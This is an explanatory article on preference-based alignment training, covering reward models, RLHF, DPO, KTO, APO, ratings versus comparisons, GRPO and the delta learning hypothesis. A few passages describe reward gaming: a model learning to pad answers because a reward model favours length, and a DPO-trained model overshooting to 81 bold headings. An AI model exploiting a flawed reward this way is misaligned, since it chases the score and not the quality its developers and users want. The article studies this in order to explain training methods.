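# Absolute desirability and relative preference in alignment training, and the case for comparing near-identical responses

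## How models are trained on comparisons between responses

A large language model first learns to predict text. At each position in a corpus, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but a plausible continuation of a question may be a wrong answer, a rude one, or more questions. Developers therefore train the model further to make its answers helpful and safe, in a phase they call post-training or alignment.

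Much of this phase uses comparisons. A person or a program looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks one, the *preferred response*, as better than the other, the *rejected response*. This mark is a *relative preference*. It ranks the two responses but doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are useless. It therefore doesn't record a response's *absolute desirability*, which is how good the response is by itself, judged against a fixed standard or against what the model already produces. Developers accept this omission because comparisons are easy to get. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that people and AI judges both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one.

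### Demonstrations, then a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that became the template for later work. Researchers at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

They began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and training made those answers more probable. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of each token in the response given the prompt and the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the demonstrations, which here covered about 13,000 prompts. The method treats every example as something to imitate, so it cannot make use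 of bad answers.

Next, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs, most of which came from the fine-tuned models, for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. The team used the pairs from these rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model modified to take a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and output a single score, $r(x,y)$.

The rankings contain no scores, so the training needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about comparisons. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

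$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 9 and 8 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0.

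Let $y_w$ be the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The curve also allows for disagreement between labellers, which is common. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If labellers judged independently and every pair of responses had the same score difference, this rate would mean that the better response wins about 84% of the votes, which corresponds to a score difference of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary, so this is only a guide to the scale.

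In the last step the model writes responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the parameters towards responses with high scores. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses and may be badly mistaken outside it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of length: if labellers often preferred detailed answers to terse ones, the reward model may score length itself, and the language model will then learn to pad. The objective therefore includes a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model from before this step, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

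$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this objective to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

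### Direct Preference Optimization

This route is laborious. It needs a second model, and the language model has to keep generating text throughout the training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective straight from the pairs. The method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is

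$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward. Write $\rho(y)$ for a response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. When training has reached the best model,

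$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big)$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket is an *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$, where $\rho(y)$ is the probability ratio. The reward is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

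Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 when it trained its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that setting, an implicit reward of 1 means that the response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before. Because responses are long, this takes only a small increase in the probability of each token. The general English responses in Meta's preference data averaged 271 tokens, and at that length an increase of less than 4% in each token's probability is enough.

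One gradient step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and, with equal weight, in the direction that lowers the log-probability of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ scales both terms, and it is larger the more the current implicit rewards favor the rejected response. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the factor is one half. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the factor is about 0.05 and the pair has little effect on the parameters.

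Raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's can interfere, because both change the same parameters. A small enough training step on one pair will widen the preferred response's lead, but the loss does not determine whether either probability rises or falls. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the lead can grow in three ways: the preferred response's probability rises while the rejected one's falls, both rise but the preferred one's rises more, or both fall but the rejected one's falls more. Some later objectives add a rule about each response's own probability.

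DPO is still widely used. Meta tried both DPO and PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that DPO works well where no program can check an answer, and that it provides a better starting point for later reinforcement learning on checkable problems than supervised fine-tuning alone.

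### Where the pairs and the labels come from

Rafailov and colleagues describe the simplest way to get pairs, which is to sample two responses from the reference model and ask people which is better. Sampling involves chance, so the two responses differ. Other pairs come from two different models, as in Meta's data for Llama 3 and in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public NVIDIA dataset with responses from 17 models. Some pairs are written by humans. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, pairs two replies to the same Reddit post. A pair can also consist of a response and its revision. Meta's annotators edited some of the preferred responses to improve them, which gave three responses in a known order of quality, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model revise the output of the model they were training.

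Labels come from people, AI judges or a rule. Human labels are expensive; Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Annotators can also grade how strongly they prefer a response, though training often uses only which response they preferred. Meta used four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and trained only on pairs in the top two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected judgments from three to five annotators for each pair and kept the three that agreed most.

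AI judges cost less than human judges. Curci and colleagues describe a typical dataset as one in which a pool of models supplies the responses and another language model ranks them, though they also cite evidence that length and formatting influence such judges. A rule can also decide which response is preferred, without a judge. In mathematics, a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes the poem once with that condition and once without it, and the first result becomes the preferred response. A cruder rule is to always prefer the response from the larger of two models.

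The source of the responses also matters because models differ in their writing habits. *On-policy* responses are samples from the model in training ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for that model), and all others are *off-policy*. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, to cover anything from the current family of models. Off-policy pairs may teach a model about texts it would seldom produce. On-policy pairs become less on-policy as training continues, since each update changes the model that wrote them. To limit this, Meta worked in six rounds and ran DPO mainly on the newest batches. A revision pair is partly on-policy, because the model wrote the rejected response and a person or another model edited it to make the preferred one.

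### Distance and quality gap

Two responses can differ in many ways, only some of which affect which is better. The *distance* between them is how much they differ in any way. The *quality gap* is how much better the preferred response is than the rejected one. An *irrelevant difference*, such as a difference in tone when only accuracy matters, adds to the distance but is not a reason for the preference.

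Take the prompt "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and the preferred response "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969." Four rejected responses give the four combinations:

| Distance | Quality gap | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| small | small | Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969. |
| small | large | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1959. |
| large | small | The lunar module Eagle touched down on 20 July 1969, with Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on board. |
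| large | large | The Moon has long been a favourite subject of poets. |

The two pairs with a small distance are *near-identical pairs*: their responses share most of their content and differ in few respects.

Researchers measure the distance between responses in several ways. Levenshtein edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also proposes the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These measures can rank pairs differently. In the datasets of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, two responses from the model in training shared 39% of their tokens, while two responses from other models shared only 18%. Yet the edit distance was slightly greater for the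 first kind of pair (1,258 characters against 1,203), perhaps because longer texts have more characters to change.

The quality gap is usually measured as the difference between two reward-model scores, so it includes any errors the reward model makes. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measured both this gap and the edit distance between responses on the same data, and found that a larger edit distance does not always come with a larger gap. Pairs from two different models, Gemma 2 and Mistral, had an average edit distance of 542 tokens and an average gap of 0.020. Pairs from Llama 2 alone had a smaller edit distance, 427 tokens, but a larger gap, 0.028. The larger gap is partly due to selection, since the Llama pairs were the best and worst of five samples.

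Papers on preference training use the word "contrastive" in different ways. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call a pair "minimally contrastive" when the distance between its responses is small. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, use "contrastiveness" to mean a large quality gap. DPO is also called a "contrastive" objective because it compares one response with another. Advice to train on contrastive pairs may therefore mean pairs that differ a little or pairs that differ a lot.

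There is also no settled practice for choosing which pairs to use. Meta discarded pairs with "similar responses", which could mean similar wording or only similar ratings, and Zhao warns that labels on pairs that are too similar may be noisy and expensive. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that pairs with minimal differences give a clearer signal. They also argue that training has to account for how good each response is on its own, which a preference alone doesn't show. This raises the questions of what training loses when its data record only which response is better, and whether close pairs teach a model more about what makes a response good than distant pairs do.

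## What a relative preference leaves out

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a quality $r(x,y)$, where higher is better. A relative preference between two responses to the same prompt records only the sign of $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Absolute desirability compares a single response with a benchmark, either a fixed standard or the model's own level. With a fixed standard $c$, the same for every prompt, a response is desirable if $r(x,y) > c$. With the model's own level, a response is desirable if it is better than the model's current average response to that prompt. A response can meet one benchmark and miss the other. For example, a mediocre essay may miss a teacher's pass mark and still be better than a weak model's average essay.

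### The missing zero point

A pair establishes neither kind of desirability. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a shift $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and describe this ambiguity as well known. The shift can be +5 for one prompt and −20 for the next. An excellent answer to the second prompt may then score far below a useless answer to the first, yet every predicted comparison stays the same, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Collecting more pairs doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since the shift leaves the likelihood of the whole dataset unchanged.

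This makes the scores of real reward models hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores on a standard test set ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A score of −5 from this model means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Developers can use the model to pick the best of ten responses, but not to discard every response below a set quality. They can choose a zero point by convention, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues mention another convention, which sets the average reward for each prompt to zero. This erases any difference between prompts that got good responses and prompts that got bad ones.

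Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards have the same best model under the objective that DPO pursues, so losing the constant does not change that model. A shift of $f(x)$ multiplies every weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ in the formula for the best model by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes it. But this result assumes a reward for every possible response. A preference dataset typically has two responses per prompt, and DPO's loss on them depends only on how much more one response's log-probability has risen than the other's. The loss does not determine how much probability the two should have together, or how much should stay with the responses that nobody compared.

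Comparisons that include the model's own responses can show whether a response beats the model's average for a prompt. This depends on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels there too. Comparisons within prompts cannot locate a fixed standard that holds across prompts, however many are made.

### How a correct label can harm a strong model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a dataset in which preferred responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6. The responses of the model to be trained on it generally score 9. Every label is correct, but the model may get worse if training raises the probability of the responses that score 8.

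DPO can lower its loss on such a pair in three ways, and the table shows how their results differ. Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance of writing a 9/10 answer and a 5% chance each of writing the preferred answer and the rejected one. In every row below the first, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of five. DPO's loss depends only on that factor, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls from 0.693 to 0.616 in all three cases.

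| Change in probability | 9/10 answer | Preferred (8/10) | Rejected (6/10) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% | 8.80 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | 76% | 20% | 4% | 8.68 |
| Both up | 40% | 50% | 10% | 8.20 |
| Both down | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 8.96 |

Raising both answers lowers the average the most, because all of their new probability comes from the 9s. Lowering both raises the average, but only because the table assumes that the freed probability goes to the 9s. The loss doesn't ensure this, and in a real model the probability could go to something worse than either answer. When the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls, the effect on the average depends on how much each changes. If the preferred answer had only doubled, to 10%, and the rejected one had fallen to 2%, the average would have risen to 8.84, since most of the new 8s would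 have replaced 6s.

This kind of mismatch is common. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained. They judged the models' strength by their rankings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes, so the figure reflects the models' overall strength rather than the quality of each response.

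### KTO: labels on single responses

One remedy is to drop the pairs and label each response by itself as desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training objective for such labels, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people perceive outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size.

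With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model, KTO's loss on a single response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta \log\rho(y) - \beta z_0\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \beta\log\rho(y)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

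The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\log\rho$ over responses sampled from the current model. To lower the loss, a desirable response must gain more probability than the model's typical response has, and an undesirable one must gain less or fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages crude changes. If the model raises the probability of a desirable response in a way that also moves it far from the reference model overall, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

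Sampling fresh responses to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so the method instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages $\log\rho$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. No gradient passes through it, so it affects only how much each example counts.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats examples that the model gets badly wrong. Its gradient on a response contains the factor $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, where $t = \beta\log\rho(y) - \beta z_0$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $t$ is 0 and falls to about 0.05 when $t$ is 3 or −3. The corresponding factor in DPO approaches 1 as the implicit rewards increasingly favor the rejected response. KTO therefore barely updates on a "desirable" response that has become much less probable. This helps if the label is wrong, but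 Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also prevent the model from learning from examples that are merely hard.

In the KTO experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With UltraFeedback as the training data, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, from 40.0 to 53.5. Keeping only one response from each pair, which halves the data, still gave 50.0. Fixing the reference point at zero gave 49.5. KTO also tolerated imbalanced data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than with DPO after 90% of the desirable examples were removed, with $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate.

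The absolute labels in these experiments came from comparisons, so the results don't show that such labels carry more information than comparisons do. Ethayarajh and colleagues called each preferred response desirable and each rejected one undesirable, which they describe as a naive assumption. The gains therefore came from how the loss uses the labels, not from new information in them. For data with real ratings, they suggest treating scores above some threshold as desirable, which would introduce a fixed standard. They also prove that such a standard matters in principle. In their model, if the reference point stays fixed, adding $f(x)$ to the reward changes how much people value each response but leaves every Bradley–Terry preference the same.

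### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that desirability depends on the model being trained. A response that would improve a weak model may make a stronger one worse. In their example, KTO would treat an 8/10 response as desirable and raise its probability in a model that already writes 9s. A fixed standard wouldn't prevent this, since an 8 passes most reasonable thresholds. The objection applies more to labels that ignore the model than to KTO's formula, because KTO would lower the probability of the 8s if someone relabelled them as undesirable for this model.

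Their own remedy, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), keeps the pairs and adds *anchoring*, a rule about whether each response's own probability should rise or fall. Let $\hat r_w = \beta\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\hat r_l = \beta\log\rho(y_l)$ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The two main variants are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

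$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero trains the model to raise the likelihood of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. Each term of its loss contains only one of the responses, so a large fall in the rejected response's likelihood cannot make up for a fall in the preferred one's, as it can in DPO. APO-zero is very close to KTO. If the reference point is zero and both weights are 1, KTO's losses on the two members of a pair add up to the APO-zero loss plus a constant.

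APO-down pushes both responses down, and the rejected one further. Its first term lowers the preferred response, while its second widens the lead over the rejected one. At the start of training, the two terms push the preferred response equally hard in opposite directions, so only the rejected response is pushed directly. Once a lead has opened up, the first term is stronger and the preferred response is pushed down too, as long as its implicit reward has fallen by less than the size of the lead. Beyond that point the push reverses, which stops the preferred response from falling as far as the rejected one.

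APO-zero fits when the preferred responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down fits when they are worse, as in the example of the 8s and the 9s. DPO doesn't fix the direction, which can change during training. On held-out pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards behaved like those of APO-zero at first and like those of APO-down for the rest of the run.

There are cases that neither variant handles. If the model usually scores 5/10, both responses in the 8/6 pair are better than its usual output, yet APO-zero still lowers the likelihood of the 6. A third variant could raise the likelihood of both, and "Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions" notes that further objectives of this family can be defined.

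Choosing a variant also requires the information that a preference leaves out. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues inferred it from the source of the responses. By their rule, APO-zero suits revisions by a stronger model, and APO-down suits responses that come mostly from weaker models. Their benchmark results mostly agreed with this rule, but it is coarse because it picks one variant for a whole dataset, whose pairs may vary. They suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing a variant for each pair. Even a Bradley–Terry reward model could work if it also scored some responses to the same prompt from the model being trained, since the choice depends only on differences between scores.

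### Asking for ratings instead of comparisons

Asking people to rate a response, say from 1 to 5, would be a more direct way to learn how good it is. But people use scales differently. One annotator's 3 may be another's 4, so an average rating reflects the annotators' habits as well as the quality of the responses.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate 150 Chinese paintings and compare them in pairs, on five aspects such as composition and brush technique. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings, and the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But the comparisons gave no scale that held across categories of painting.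 To get one, the team used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, and used the comparisons to determine the order around them. Without these fixed points, two standard methods of turning comparisons into scores gave results almost twice as far apart.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains both kinds of judgment on the same language model responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. They could not call the two equal, but they could say that neither was valid, which is an absolute judgment. Wang and colleagues excluded those answers, along with pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving 7,118 pairs.

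The two kinds of judgment agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, so near-identical responses may often get the same rating even when one is better.

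Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 91.5%, or 92.7% if pairs with a stronger preference counted for more. Training on ratings first and then on these weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. The differences are small, and because RewardBench tests only relative judgments, it does not measure the main strength of the ratings model, which is that its scores have a fixed meaning, from 0 for a response that is not helpful at all to 4 for a perfectly helpful one.

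Other work found much less agreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, comparisons of the same responses, with "equal" as an allowed answer. They checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons by humans and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

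Most of these conflicts involve a tie under one method and a preference under the other. Humans rated one response higher but preferred the other in 14% of comparisons, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 9%. The human figure is troubling because, when both methods produced a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary noise, since people also disagree with each other when they use the same method. The gap in quality seems to matter too, because Bansal and colleagues found that conflicting verdicts were more common on responses that annotators saw as close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges, whose inconsistency and disagreement with humans both depend on the gap within the pair.

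The set-up probably explains much of the contrast with *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Its annotators saw both responses when they rated each one, so their ratings were already partly comparisons, and the researchers removed the pairs with the most disagreement. Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate each response alone. Annotators may also look for different things when rating than when comparing. In one case, those who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down for its density.

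Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found a lower rate of conflict for a different AI judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, ties included. They reduced this to 14.9% by using a finer scale and averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by probability. At least part of the conflict therefore comes from coarse scales.

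The choice between ratings and comparisons can even affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on ratings and one on comparisons, to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. Each reward model beat the other when humans evaluated the responses the same way its training data was collected. When humans compared the chosen responses with those of another model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When humans rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

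### Group averages in reinforcement learning

In some tasks absolute scores are easy to get. A program can check a mathematical answer and award 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, whatever the other answers were. A popular way of training on such scores nevertheless turns them back into relative ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as a simpler alternative to PPO. PPO trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO has the language model write a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

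$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct one gets only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The same correct answer counts for more when the model usually fails.

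Subtracting the mean removes any constant $f(x)$, just as taking a difference does in the Bradley–Terry model. This suits rewards learned from comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) also notes that it matches how reward models are trained. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale as well, so a group with scores of 8 and 9 has the same advantages as a group with scores of 1 and 5, provided the same share of responses gets the higher score in each. The version in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) never divides by less than 1, which keeps it from magnifying small differences.

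The resemblance to training on pairs is exact in one respect. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) considers a group of $K$ answers of which $m$ are correct and $n$ are wrong. Leaving aside a safeguard that limits the size of each update, the direction of a GRPO step is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\right)$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ is the average, over the correct answers, of the direction that raises an answer's log-probability, and $\bar s^{-}$ is the same average over the wrong ones. This equals a weighted sum over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and for each pair the step raises one and lowers the other, as in DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar pairwise form. With only two answers, one correct and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as essentially a DPO-style loss.

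The absolute score is lost altogether when all answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. In both cases $mn$ is zero and the group has no effect, although a checker can easily tell them apart. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the model first solves on its tenth attempt, so a group of eight attempts has no effect. This problem is most common in small groups. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, both answers in a group of two will be wrong 81% of the time. Some developers filter out such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

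GRPO still compares each answer with an estimate of the model's own level, which a ready-made preference pair lacks. The estimate is the average score of a group of answers written by the model in training. Suppose a model that usually scores 9 writes seven answers worth 9 and one worth 8. The 8 is below average, so training lowers its probability. In a preference dataset, the same 8 would be the preferred response if it were paired with a 6. But GRPO discards the fixed standard, so the best essay in a poor group is still above average, and training makes it more probable.

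## Whether the quality gap alone can teach

The example of the 8s and the 9s suggests that a correctly labelled pair of mediocre responses can make a strong model worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs can also improve it. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap. They hypothesise that in some natural preference pairs, the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes, so fine-tuning on it would hurt or at best do nothing. Yet training the model to prefer that response to a worse one makes the model better than either response. They claim only that such pairs exist, not that any quality gap will have this effect.

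Pan and colleagues hold that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They think it is unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the preferred ones in its data.

### Counting bold sections

Geng and colleagues began with a toy case in which a response was better the more sections with bold headings it had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote 5.9 such sections on average. The researchers trained copies of it on responses with known numbers of sections.

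| Training | Sections in the preferred (or imitated) response | Sections in the rejected response | Sections the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating three-section responses lowered the model's section count from its starting level of 5.9, as expected. Training the model to prefer those same responses to two-section ones raised the count to 81.1. Two controls show that this rise depended on the direction of the preference. Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, below anything in the data, and using pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on nine-section responses also overshot, taking the count far past nine, but only the preference pairs raised the count using examples that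 were all below the starting level.

So a relative signal can push a model beyond its data, but it has no stopping point. The model that wrote 81 sections had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred response more strongly over the rejected one, and no pair contained a response with too many headings. If the aim had been a readable answer, the model passed the right number of headings before it reached 81 sections, and nothing in the pairs indicated what that number was.

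### Weak responses and stronger models

For a more natural test, Geng and colleagues created UltraFeedback-Weak by removing from UltraFeedback every response from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuning lowered the average by almost eight points, from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5.

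Some of the preferred responses may still have been better than the student's own. To rule this out, the team had the 8-billion-parameter student write the preferred responses and took the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. DPO on these pairs raised the student's average from 63.9 to 64.3. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on the student's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

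The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Its developers had large models write responses and paid for GPT-4o to score them, at a cost that Geng and colleagues put at about $10,000. The cheaper recipe kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model of the same family, with no judge at all. These are the averages over 11 benchmarks:

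| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several larger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, even though GPT-4o rated its preferred responses lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Although Qwen 2.5 3B is described as "weak", it matches the student on average and scores far higher in competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2), so part of the gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. That can't explain other gains. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, training raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6, while Qwen scored only 64.0.

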